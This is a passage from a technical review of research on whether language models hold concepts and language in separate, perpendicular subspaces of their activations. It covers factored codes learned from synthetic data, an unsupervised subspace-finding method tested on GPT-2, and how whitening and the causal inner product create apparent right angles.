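The main model had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in its activations. This number dropped below ten early in training and then settled at 11, very close to the factored prediction. The researchers found much the same in models with up to 480 dimensions, which suggests that the result doesn't arise just because a 120-dimensional stream is too small for the complete joint code.

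To test whether the subspaces were orthogonal, they varied the symbols of one process while keeping those of the other four fixed. They centred the resulting activations, repeated this for many choices of the fixed symbols, and applied PCA to all the centred activations together. Doing this for each process gave five subspaces.

The two switches show why this test is stricter than comparing averages. In the joint code, varying the first switch moves the activation along (0.3, 0.7, −0.3, −0.7) when the second switch's probability is 0.3, and along (0.6, 0.4, −0.6, −0.4) when it is 0.6. These two directions span a plane that contains the interaction direction. Varying the second switch gives another plane that contains the interaction direction, so the two planes share a line and together span three dimensions instead of four. In the factored code, each switch has one direction and the two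 together span two dimensions.

In the trained model, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while all the data together needed 12, so the subspaces overlapped only a little. The paper mistakenly treats matching totals as a sign of orthogonality, but they show only that the subspaces are disjoint. In the tilted example, the concept and language subspaces are disjoint but not perpendicular.

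Principal angles give better evidence for orthogonality. Before training, the subspaces for different processes overlapped substantially. After training, the two main directions for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for every other process. Confining the activations to 11 dimensions wouldn't by itself produce this, since the squared cosines of the principal angles between two random planes in that space average 2/11, or about 0.18.

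The separation begins in the embedding table, before any attention or MLP. The table had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, which is the number of dimensions an additive code for the symbols would need. Each of the three processes with three symbols needs two dimensions, and each of the two processes with four symbols needs three ($3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$).

### When the factors are not independent

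The researchers next let the symbol from each process change the rules that the next process follows. The factors can then be correlated across texts, but they are still conditionally independent given the tokens, because each token reveals all the symbols. A factored code is still lossless, and the activations again collapsed to 10 dimensions.

In a harder version, random tokens replaced a fixed share of the originals. Each replacement removes a token's information about all five processes at once. If later tokens make it more likely that an earlier one was a replacement, the estimates for all five processes should change together. A factored code can't represent this dependence, so a model that uses one loses some accuracy.

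At every noise level from 0.1% to 50%, the activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions, and the expansion was larger when there was more noise. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the activations stayed close to the noise-free pattern even at the end of training. The researchers conclude that transformers are biased towards factored codes, even when these codes make predictions worse.

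Another possible explanation for the early collapse is that gradient descent often learns whatever reduces the error most before it learns refinements. Separate estimates for the five processes probably improve predictions much more than the correlations between them do, so a model might pass through a factored stage without any tendency towards perpendicular subspaces. The cause is also not specific to transformers, since recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one token at a time, also came closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. Some needed more than ten dimensions, though (about 16 in a network with 64).

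These experiments show that next-token prediction alone can produce nearly orthogonal subspaces, without labels or a special architecture. They are less informative about how close to orthogonal the subspaces in a large language model would be, because every token in the artificial data carries clean information about every factor. Tokens in real text often carry a lot of information about one attribute and almost none about another.

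### Why features that occur together should separate

Counting dimensions doesn't explain how an attribute with tens of thousands of values, such as the identity of the previous token, could fit into a small subspace. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, give an explanation based on superposition. (Xinting Huang is not the Jing Huang of *RAVEL*.)

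Huang and Hahn argue that whether features can overlap depends more on whether they are mutually exclusive than on whether they are sparse, which is the usual explanation. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "of", so the features for these two tokens can share space without interfering. Two features that always appear together would interfere every time, even if both are rare.

The pentagon of features in two dimensions, from the first section, shows how bad this interference can be. If two features at non-neighbouring corners are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly at the corner between them and has a length of 0.62. The network would read 0.62 for the inactive feature at that corner and only 0.19 for each of the two active features.

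Suppose that features come in groups that vary independently, with at most one feature active per group at a time. Each group corresponds to an attribute, and its features to the attribute's values. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together, which happens often between groups but never within one. The best arrangement therefore gives each group its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, with superposition inside each subspace.

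Huang and Hahn tested this in the toy network that Elhage and colleagues used. The network had 12 dimensions to represent 40 features, split into two groups of 20. In each group, one random feature was active 75% of the time, and none was active otherwise. After training, features overlapped with others in their own group but were perpendicular to every feature in the other group. Each group used about five dimensions, and the network reconstructed 94% of the variance.

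The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, as the argument predicts, because the two groups were then rarely active together. It also broke down when there were too few dimensions. With four groups in ten dimensions, the two groups whose individual features were rarest shared space. Nearly every word has both a language and a meaning, so the two are usually active together, which favours separation.

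### Neighbor distance minimization

If a real model has such subspaces, we should be able to find them without labels. Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization, relies on activations looking simpler when we view one attribute at a time.

In the orthogonal version of the example with "king", "bridge" and "justice" in French and Finnish, we can split the three dimensions into the horizontal plane and the vertical axis. Each French word then lands exactly on its Finnish translation in the plane, and all the words in one language land at the same point on the axis, so every word has a neighbour at distance zero in each part. If we instead split the space into the first axis and the plane of the other two, every word's nearest neighbour in that plane is at distance 1. This wrong split mixes language with part of the concept, which produces more distinct combinations and spreads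 the points out.

The method searches for a split with small distances as follows.

1. Collect activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$ from ordinary text.
2. Choose a rotation $R$, and cut each rotated activation $\hat h_n = R h_n$ into blocks of coordinates $\hat h_n^{(1)}, \dots, \hat h_n^{(S)}$. Each block describes the activation's position in one subspace. For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, the method starts with 24 blocks of 32.
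3. Within each block, find the nearest neighbour of every activation, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the average distance.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks, which measures how much the contents of one reveal about the other. Divide it by the number of dimensions in the two blocks.
5. Merge pairs whose result exceeds a threshold, and continue adjusting the rotation. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

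The quantity to minimise in the third step is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)} \big\rVert,$$

where $n^*$ is the nearest neighbour of activation $n$ within block $s$, and can be different in each block. The merging step is necessary because a large attribute may need more than one of the original blocks. Two blocks that each hold half of it will have high mutual information however the method turns them.

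Huang and Hahn also give a justification that doesn't assume groups of exclusive features. Distances between neighbours are a standard way to estimate entropy, which measures how spread out a variable is. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole activation unchanged, so reducing the entropies of the blocks makes them less dependent on one another. The method follows this argument only loosely, because it leaves out the logarithm in the entropy estimate and doesn't weight blocks by their dimension.

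In the toy network, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly, with six dimensions each. It also found the right number of subspaces, with the right dimensions, when the 40 features came in four groups. In larger networks with 160 and 400 features, a few of the final subspaces mixed features from different groups, mainly because the search for a rotation got stuck.

Because $R$ is a rotation, the method considers only perpendicular subspaces. In the tilted version of the example, no perpendicular split reduces all the distances to zero, so the method could not recover the concept plane and the language line exactly.

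### The test on GPT-2

No one knows the full structure of a real model, but earlier work has traced how GPT-2 small solves two simple tasks. In one, it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Researchers therefore know some of the information that the residual stream carries at certain layers and tokens.

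Huang and Hahn used this knowledge to design five tests. In each, they changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the starting year, and performed an interchange intervention on one subspace at a time. If a single subspace carries the year, the answer should change only when they swap that subspace.

They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has all the effect. A very large subspace could produce a high score simply by containing almost everything, so they also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. They regard scores above 0.6 as satisfactory.

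The strongest competitor used clusters of features found by a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the three scores in the order just described.

| Information changed | Neighbor distance minimization | Clusters of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| previous token (layer 4) | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| position of the repeated name (layer 6) | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
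| position of the repeated name (layer 8) | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| the repeated name itself (layer 8) | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| starting year (layer 9) | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |
| average | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Two versions of PCA averaged 0.38 and 0.32. A random rotation and the model's original coordinates both averaged 0.21.

In the year test, a score of about 0.7 meant that most, but not all, of the information about the year was in one subspace. The method had divided layer 9 into 13 subspaces. Swapping one of them, which had 64 dimensions, lowered the total probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points. Swapping the next most influential subspace lowered it by 5.4 points, and swapping any of the others lowered it by no more than 1.9.

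The method scored lower than the clusters on three of the fifteen measures, all in layer 8. For the position of the repeated name, it scored lower on both the raw effect and the effect relative to variance. One version of PCA also scored higher than the method on the second of these, with 0.51. For the name itself, the method scored lower on the raw effect, with 0.50 against the clusters' 0.74. The comparison also slightly favours the new method because it produced more subspaces, and the highest possible coefficient rises with the number of subspaces, from about 0.86 with 7 to about 0.91 with 11. The clusters gave between 7 and 9.

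Huang and Hahn chose the method's settings by its score on these same tests, so the figure of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. The average ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 over the 24 combinations of settings in their main search. Twenty-two of the combinations beat the best result for the clusters, which Huang and Hahn had also tuned on the tests, so the advantage doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings.

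The choice of text matters more. The results above used activations from a text collection called MiniPile. With OpenWebText, which is closer to GPT-2's own training data, the best average was 0.61. If the subspaces were a fixed property of the model, one would hope to find nearly the same ones with either collection. Huang and Hahn suggest that the difference may be due to MiniPile's greater variety. Even so, a subspace found this way depends partly on the texts used.

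They also tried to interpret each subspace by finding other texts whose activations were close to a given activation within it. For the word "a" in a passage about software licences, one subspace in layer 4 matched other occurrences of "a". Another matched texts in which the previous word was also "under", a third matched words at nearly the same position in a text, and a fourth matched passages about licences or permission.

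These interpretations mostly held for other words too. But five of the eleven subspaces in that layer carried slightly different versions of the recent context, and two had no clear meaning. Another subspace signalled repetition when an uncommon token had occurred before, and otherwise encoded the token itself. This switch might be a real feature of GPT-2, or the method might have mixed two subspaces together.

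### Knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training

Huang and Hahn then applied the method to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They used prompts that contradict what the model has learned. In one example, they stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked for the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training.

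To separate the two sources, they prepared two altered versions of each prompt. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name keeps the claim in the prompt but gives the model nothing to recall. Replacing only the first mention keeps Planck in the final question, but the false claim is no longer about Planck. They then inserted the contents of one subspace from an altered prompt into the original at every token.

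Qwen normally gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Inserting one 256-dimensional subspace from the first altered version raised this to 100%, while inserting the same subspace from the second version left the share of recalled answers unchanged. That subspace therefore affected recall but not copying. A 64-dimensional subspace had the opposite pattern. Gemma also had subspaces that strongly affected one and had a negligible effect on the other. With PCA, random rotations or the original coordinates, subspaces that affected one source of knowledge tended to affect the other too.

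This is good evidence that the two processes depend on different parts of the activation at that layer, but Huang and Hahn had again picked the best of several settings. They also warn that a subspace involved in recall may not contain the recalled fact. It could instead carry the name that the model uses to look up the fact, or a signal that the name has appeared before. Researchers have traced how GPT-2 handles its two tasks, but nobody has done the same for these models and prompts.

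Huang and Hahn did not look for separate subspaces for language and meaning, and doing so may be difficult. They avoided testing pairs such as a city's continent and country because the two are so strongly correlated that the method might merge them. Language and topic are also correlated in ordinary text, though less strongly. A balanced set of translations would remove the correlation, but the experimenter would need labels to prepare it.

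### SVD of a single text

A simpler way to avoid labels is to apply SVD to the activations of one text and treat the main directions as the subspace that text uses. In the forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) describes trying this with Llama 3 8B, hoping that texts on different topics would share directions for English grammar and differ in directions for their subject matter.

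The post's main example is a short passage about the meaning of life. The post stacks the vectors from all layers and tokens into one matrix, applies SVD, and then restricts what each layer can add to the residual stream to the top $n$ directions. With 1,886 of the 4,096 directions, the model assigns the passage as high a probability as without the restriction. When the restricted model generates new text without a prompt, it produces broken sentences about how to be happy, so the subspace retains some information about the topic.

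For four texts on different subjects, the number of shared dimensions was within about 1% of the chance value $mn/d$. Across 1,291 texts that Llama generated, even the least-used direction belonged to the subspaces of about half of them. tailcalled describes this as a null result and suggests possible reasons, including superposition and pooling all the layers.

The result is weak evidence against separate subspaces because the test could easily have missed them. For two random subspaces of 1,886 dimensions, the squared cosines add up to about 868. If the two texts also shared a 20-dimensional subspace for English exactly, the expected total would rise only to about 874, an increase of 0.7%. The passage is also just 64 words long, so the model's 32 layers give little more than 2,000 vectors, and 1,886 directions are most of what those vectors could span. Above all, a single text doesn't vary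 in language while its meaning stays fixed, so SVD can't show which of the resulting directions belong to which attribute.

### Starting from the predicted token

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* splits each activation into four parts according to their relation to the model's next prediction. At the last step, a language model scores each possible token by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector for that token. The first part is the activation's projection onto the vector for the highest-scoring token. To find the second part, the method subtracts this projection, applies PCA to the remainders from many prompts, and keeps the component of each remainder along the main directions. Repeating the PCA step on what is left gives the third part, and the fourth is the rest.

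The study applied this to 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For prompts with a one-word answer, the first three parts together had an effective dimension below 20 in every model, however wide its residual stream was. The method allows at most 12 dimensions each for the second and third parts, so they could not have grown in proportion to the model.

Disrupting the second part changed the output immediately and often changed the kind of task the model seemed to be doing. Disrupting the third part usually changed the output only several tokens later. The fourth part has little variance per dimension and little direct influence on the next token, but the models still needed it to generate text.

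The four parts are perpendicular in all 18 models, but removing each part before looking for the next guarantees this. Even random points would give four perpendicular parts. The procedure doesn't determine whether disrupting one part affects the output sooner than disrupting another, so those effects are evidence about the models. However, they show when a direction matters rather than which attribute it carries.

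Neighbor distance minimization has the same limitation, since any rotation divides the space into perpendicular blocks. Swapping its subspaces does have far more concentrated effects than swapping perpendicular blocks from a random rotation, with an average score of 0.71 compared with 0.21, and this supports the subspaces it finds. In the artificial data with five processes, however, the researchers estimated each subspace separately and nothing forced the subspaces to be perpendicular, so the right angles there are a finding.

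## Ellipsoidal clouds and the choice of inner product

SVD describes any cloud of activations as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one perpendicular axis for each singular direction. Differences between the ellipsoids of several languages can reveal something about the model, but the ellipsoid shape itself does not, because SVD produces it whatever the cloud looks like. Each ellipsoid also gives an alternative way to measure angles, and under some of these alternatives almost any two attributes are perpendicular.

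### What an ellipsoid leaves out

The ellipsoid comes from the covariance matrix. For activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$ with average $m$, this is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (h_n - m)(h_n - m)^\top .$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are the singular directions of the centred data, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The ellipsoid is the set of points $h$ where $(h-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-m) = 1$, so each of its axes extends one standard deviation from the centre $m$.

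Very different clouds can have the same covariance. In two dimensions, consider a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, four tight clusters at the points (±1, ±1), and a ring of radius √2. All three have the identity matrix as their covariance, so SVD gives the same circle for each. Yet the Gaussian cloud is densest at the centre, where the other two have no points at all. A researcher who wants to claim that activations really form an ellipsoid has to test the shape separately, for example by checking whether the values along many different directions follow a bell curve. (A mixture of many small ellipsoids may fit real activations better than one large one.)

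### Comparing the clouds of two languages

In the grid of translated words, the covariance of the activations for language $j$ is

$$\Sigma_j = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i (u_i + r_{ij})(u_i + r_{ij})^\top .$$

Without interaction, this matrix is the same for every language, so the clouds differ only in their centres. Matching clouds are weak evidence for additivity, as the XLM-R study showed. If two clouds contain the same concepts but differ in shape, size or orientation, there must be some interaction, so a mismatch is stronger evidence against additivity.

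In an earlier variant of the worked example, the French and Finnish clouds differ in orientation. The French activations for "king", "bridge" and "justice" are (2, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 2) and (−1, −1, 2), and the Finnish ones are (2, 0, 1), (−1, 1, −2) and (−1, −1, −2). Both clouds have variances of 4, 2/3 and 0 along their axes, but their long axes are perpendicular, along (1, 0, −1) in French and (1, 0, 1) in Finnish. No linear probe can separate the two languages. A curved rule can, since $z(1-x)$ is positive for all three French activations (1, 4 and 4) and negative for all three Finnish ones (−1, −4 and −4).

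This agrees with a classical result in statistics. Suppose that two languages are equally common and have Gaussian clouds with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$. The best guess for an activation $h$ is the language with the higher probability density at that point, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

$$\tfrac12\, h^\top(\Sigma_2^{-1} - \Sigma_1^{-1})\,h + (\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 - \Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2)^\top h + \text{constant}.$$

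When the covariances are equal, the first term vanishes and the boundary between the languages is flat, so no other rule can beat a linear probe. Otherwise, the best boundary is curved.

A curved boundary may still be only slightly better than a flat one. In the earlier grid where "king" in French moved to (5, 0, 1), the variance along the first axis is 8 in French and 2 in Finnish, but the third coordinate separates the languages perfectly. Linear readability depends on the distance between the centres relative to the spread.

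With equal covariances, the best probe is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$, which usually points in a different direction from the language difference $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. In the tilted version of the example, where the language vectors lean towards "king", the difference is (1.2, 0, 1.6). If we add a little noise with variance 0.01 in every direction, the best probe is about (0.6, 0, 160). It depends almost entirely on the third axis because the concepts add variation along the first axis but none along the third.

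Comparing clouds requires parallel texts and a control for sampling error. Two halves of the French data will also have slightly different covariances, so a difference between French and Finnish indicates interaction only if it is larger than that. Chang and colleagues compared clouds in XLM-R that came from unrelated web pages, so the differences between the clouds might also reflect what people write about in each language.

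### Angles depend on the inner product

The ordinary dot product is one of many inner products, which are rules for computing lengths and angles. Any symmetric matrix $G$ with positive eigenvalues defines another:

$$\langle a, b\rangle_G = a^\top G\, b .$$

Using $G$ is the same as applying a linear map $T$ with $T^\top T = G$ and then taking the ordinary dot product. The change of coordinates that straightened the tilted example earlier leaves the concept plane alone and sends the language direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0, 0, 1). Its matrix, and the inner product that it defines, are

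$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.75\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.75\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ -0.75 & 0 & 2.125\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under this inner product, the language direction's product with (1, 0, 0) is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, and its product with (0, 1, 0) is also zero. Language is now perpendicular to the concept plane, although the activations have not moved. For any two subspaces that meet only at the origin, some inner product makes them perpendicular. A different inner product could bring perpendicular subspaces to within one degree of each other.

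*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measures how much this matters in two small image classifiers. Cain multiplied the activations before the last layer by an invertible matrix and that layer's weights by the inverse, which left the predictions unchanged. The cosine similarity between two images changed by an average of 0.13 in a network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in one for small photographs. Each image's ten nearest neighbours also changed. The average Jaccard overlap between the old and new lists (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either list) was 0.72 in both networks. Cain reads this as a change in 28% of the neighbours, but two lists of ten with that overlap share more than eight neighbours, so the change is closer to 16%.

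The residual stream allows less freedom in the choice of inner product than these classifiers do. Each attention module and MLP first normalises its input, partly by dividing it by a measure of its length. Most invertible matrices, unlike rotations, change the vector's length, so later weights can't undo their effect exactly. This is some reason to use ordinary angles in the middle layers, though it does not show that the model relies on them. After the final normalisation, a linear map turns the activation into scores for the next token, and that map can undo any invertible matrix.

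### How whitening creates right angles

Whitening changes coordinates to turn an ellipsoidal cloud into a spherical one, which amounts to choosing $G = \Sigma^{-1}$. This can stop a few directions with large variance from dominating the angles. But if the data come from a balanced grid with no interaction, whitening by their covariance makes the concept and language subspaces perpendicular whenever they are disjoint.

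To see why, write $\Sigma_u = \frac1p\sum_i u_i u_i^\top$ and $\Sigma_v = \frac1q\sum_j v_j v_j^\top$ for the covariances of the concept vectors and the language vectors. In a balanced additive grid the products of the two kinds of vector cancel, so $\Sigma = \Sigma_u + \Sigma_v$. (If the data do not fill the whole space, we work inside the subspace that they span.) Take any vector $b$ in the language subspace and let $x = \Sigma^{-1} b$. Then

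$$b = \Sigma_u x + \Sigma_v x .$$

The vector $\Sigma_u x$ is a weighted sum of concept vectors, so it lies in the concept subspace. It also equals $b - \Sigma_v x$, which lies in the language subspace. Since the two subspaces meet only at the origin, $\Sigma_u x = 0$. It follows that

$$0 = x^\top \Sigma_u x = \frac1p \sum_i (u_i \cdot x)^2 ,$$

so $x$ is perpendicular to every concept vector. For any $a$ in the concept subspace, the whitened inner product is therefore $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b = a \cdot x = 0$.

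In the tilted example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.36 & 0 & 0.48\\ 0 & 0.67 & 0\\ 0.48 & 0 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0\\0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1.25\end{pmatrix},$$

and the result is perpendicular to the concept plane. The outcome would be the same if the language direction were one degree away from that plane. A right angle after this kind of whitening is therefore no evidence of orthogonality in the original space. It follows from additivity and disjointness, which a researcher can test without whitening anything.

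With few activations, whitening can make the attributes perpendicular even if their effects are not additive. A grid of 72 words in five languages has 360 activations, which will normally span 359 dimensions around their average in a 4,096-dimensional stream. Whitening them by their own covariance puts all 360 at the same distance from one another, which removes all information about their original arrangement. The row averages and column averages, measured from the overall average, are then exactly perpendicular, however large the interaction between word and language.

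Whitening is still useful for interventions. The standard interchange intervention failed in the tilted example because the projection used the same direction to read the language and to write it. In whitened coordinates, the same procedure reads the language as $1.25z$ and writes it along (0.6, 0, 0.8). Replacing the language part of French "bridge" with that of Finnish "king" then moves the activation by exactly −2 along the language direction and produces Finnish "bridge".

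*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports a case in real models where the answer depends on this choice. It compares the planes for two attributes that it calls timers, one of which concerns language. Whitening the variation among activations with the same attribute values raised the angle between the planes to the range for unrelated subspaces. The angle was smaller without whitening largely because of one direction with 5.1 times the variance of a random direction. Removing that direction raised the angle between the remaining directions from 54.8 to 78.3 degrees.

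The shared direction alone gave about 47% of the above-chance accuracy that the whole language plane gave for the language timer. The overlap therefore involved information about the attribute and was not merely a product of the narrow cloud in which all the activations lie. Whitening made the overlap harder to see.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed an inner product based on the model's output word vectors instead of its activations. If $\gamma_y$ is the vector that scores token $y$ and $h$ is the final activation, the probability of that token is

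$$P(y \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,h\cdot\gamma_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,h\cdot\gamma_{y'}}} .$$

For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma_y$ by $A\gamma_y$ and every $h$ by $(A^{-1})^\top h$ leaves all the scores, and so the probabilities, unchanged. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it cannot determine which inner product is right. Park and colleagues therefore require a *causal inner product*, in which two concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as English–French and male–female, have perpendicular directions.

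They then derive a formula from an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random from the vocabulary (rather than from running text), learning that it is French should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Given enough concepts that vary freely, this assumption narrows down the possible inner products, and the simplest is

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma' ,$$

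which is whitening by the covariance of the output vectors. The derivation has two weak points. It needs as many concepts as there are dimensions, 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B, all able to vary freely of one another. It also leaves as many numbers undetermined as there are dimensions, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting them. They choose the values that give the formula above.

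The main argument for this inner product is that it connects angles to the model's behaviour. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average difference between the output vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". If we add $\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$ to the final activation, the log-odds between any two tokens $y_1$ and $y_0$ change by

$$\alpha\, \langle \bar\gamma,\; \gamma_{y_1} - \gamma_{y_0}\rangle_C .$$

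A causal inner product of zero therefore means that steering one concept does not affect the choice between $y_1$ and $y_0$. In LLaMA-2-7B, adding the male–female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next token instead of "king". Over a set of similar prompts, it raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed those of "King" against "king". These results are not independent of the measured angles, because the formula makes both measures of the same quantity. But they give a right angle under the causal inner product a practical meaning that a right angle under the ordinary inner product lacks.

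Park and colleagues measured the angles between the directions for 27 concepts, including four language pairs and many grammatical contrasts. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts such as verb forms overlapped more. They were surprised that the ordinary dot product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2. Its clearest failure was the contrast between common and rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts until the researchers whitened the space. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still did.

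*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives some informal support. It reports that sparse autoencoders trained on a model's output vectors learned features with no coherent meaning unless the vectors were whitened first. This is a good reason to whiten before looking for features, but it is only weak evidence about whether any particular pair of attributes is perpendicular.

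The formula also applies only to the last step of the model. Most of the measurements of language and meaning come from middle layers, where the activation still has to pass through attention modules and MLPs. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) identifies how the geometry of the last step relates to that of the middle layers as a problem for future research.

### Right angles between nonsense categories

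Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the right angles under this inner product result mostly from whitening in many dimensions. A later study by Park's group had found perpendicular directions for categories and their subcategories, such as animals and mammals. Golechha and colleagues reran that study's code on new categories, including random lists with words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The random lists gave the same right angles as the real categories, and so did real categories with an untrained, random matrix of output vectors.

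They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of at least six dimensions. Whitening can make all six output vectors exactly perpendicular. If we then call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and divide the bleggs further, these invented categories meet all the conditions for a perfect hierarchy. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately, but unrelated vectors in a real model's high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular.

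Golechha and colleagues also found that "joy" words were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although they had expected the two to point in opposite directions. This result is less convincing than the other controls, because opposites tend to occur in similar sentences and their vectors need not point in opposite directions. The nonsense lists and the random matrix are enough to show that right angles alone are not evidence of learned structure. They do not cast doubt on the departures from right angles that Park and colleagues found among related concepts, because whitening does not produce those departures by itself.

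### Bilingual pairs in three models

*When Language Representations Interact* focuses on these departures. It covers the 28 pairs formed by four Germanic and four Romance languages, plus three concepts unrelated to language. For each pair, such as English–French, the researchers averaged the differences between the output vectors of words and their translations, using only words that are single tokens. They then computed the causal inner products in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

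In Qwen3-4B, the directions for most language pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. The study shows this in a heatmap, without a summary number or a random baseline. Random directions in the model's 2,560 dimensions would have cosines of about 0.02. The researchers note that whitening in a large space can make directions nearly perpendicular, and they base their conclusions on the exceptions, which tend to involve similar languages.

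The perpendicular pairs also have a simple explanation. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the vectors for four languages, then

$$(a-b)\cdot(c-d) = \tfrac12\big(\lVert a-d\rVert^2 + \lVert b-c\rVert^2 - \lVert a-c\rVert^2 - \lVert b-d\rVert^2\big).$$

This is zero whenever the four languages are equally far apart, and random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly equidistant. The exceptions mean that some languages are closer to each other than others. As noted earlier, this has little bearing on whether language is separate from meaning.

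### The matched-spectrum test

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the axes of the causal inner product help map concept directions from one language to another. A standard method is to find the rotation that best matches the directions in the first language to those in the second. If the causal inner product captures something about meaning, whitening both sets of directions before the rotation should improve the match.

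Whitening could also help simply by shrinking the directions with the most variance, whatever they encode. To separate the two explanations, Acharya and colleagues built fake covariance matrices with the real eigenvalues but random axes. They compared whitening with the real matrix, whitening with a fake one, and no whitening. They tested 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four language pairs (68 combinations), using five random versions of the fake matrix.

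| | Share of cases better than rotation alone | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| whitening with the real axes | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| whitening with random axes | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference between the two is well within chance (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from dampening the high-variance directions, though there was hardly any benefit to explain, since both kinds of whitening beat the plain rotation only about half the time. The test therefore doesn't support the causal axes, but a task on which whitening clearly helped would have tested them more fairly. The researchers also added 0.1 to every eigenvalue for numerical stability, which would weaken the whitening in any model whose eigenvalues are much smaller than 0.1.

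The same study computed directions for the 27 concepts used by Park and colleagues, taking each direction as the average difference between final-layer activations for pairs of words. It then measured how much of each direction's squared length lay along the axes on which the output vectors vary most, and summarised this in a score that is negative when a direction lies away from those axes. The average score was −0.28, and all 17 models had negative scores.

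But random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28, because they spread evenly over all the axes and most axes have little variance. The concepts avoided the high-variance axes more strongly than random directions did in 13 of the 17 models. Nine of those 13 are Qwen models. The effect appeared in only four of the eight other models and was absent in two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE, so it is much less general than the total suggests.

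In four of the models, Acharya and colleagues also examined the differences between the output vectors of the same word pairs. Unlike the activation differences, these lay more along the high-variance axes than differences between random tokens did. The causal inner product roughly predicts this contrast. It turns an output direction $\bar\gamma$ into an activation direction $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$, and multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance components. The agreement is loose because the activations came from reading the words, whereas the formula concerns predicting them.

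### A family of hypotheses

Yao and colleagues (September 2026) treat this dispute as a sign of a wider problem. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates count as redescriptions of the same representation. A claim is about the representation only if it remains true under every change that counts as a redescription. A claim that holds under more changes is stronger, but fewer kinds of claim meet that requirement.

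| Changes of coordinates allowed | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| any invertible linear map, and any shift | the dimension of a subspace, and how many dimensions two subspaces share |
| only rotations, uniform scaling and shifts | also cosines, principal angles, the participation ratio and the leading singular directions |
| only rotations and shifts | also lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

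Of the geometric claims about separateness defined earlier, only orthogonality depends on the choice of inner product. The variance shares of the two-way decomposition also depend on it, except that an interaction of exactly zero stays zero under any invertible linear map. For example, the 30% interaction in NLLB-200 would be a different percentage after whitening.

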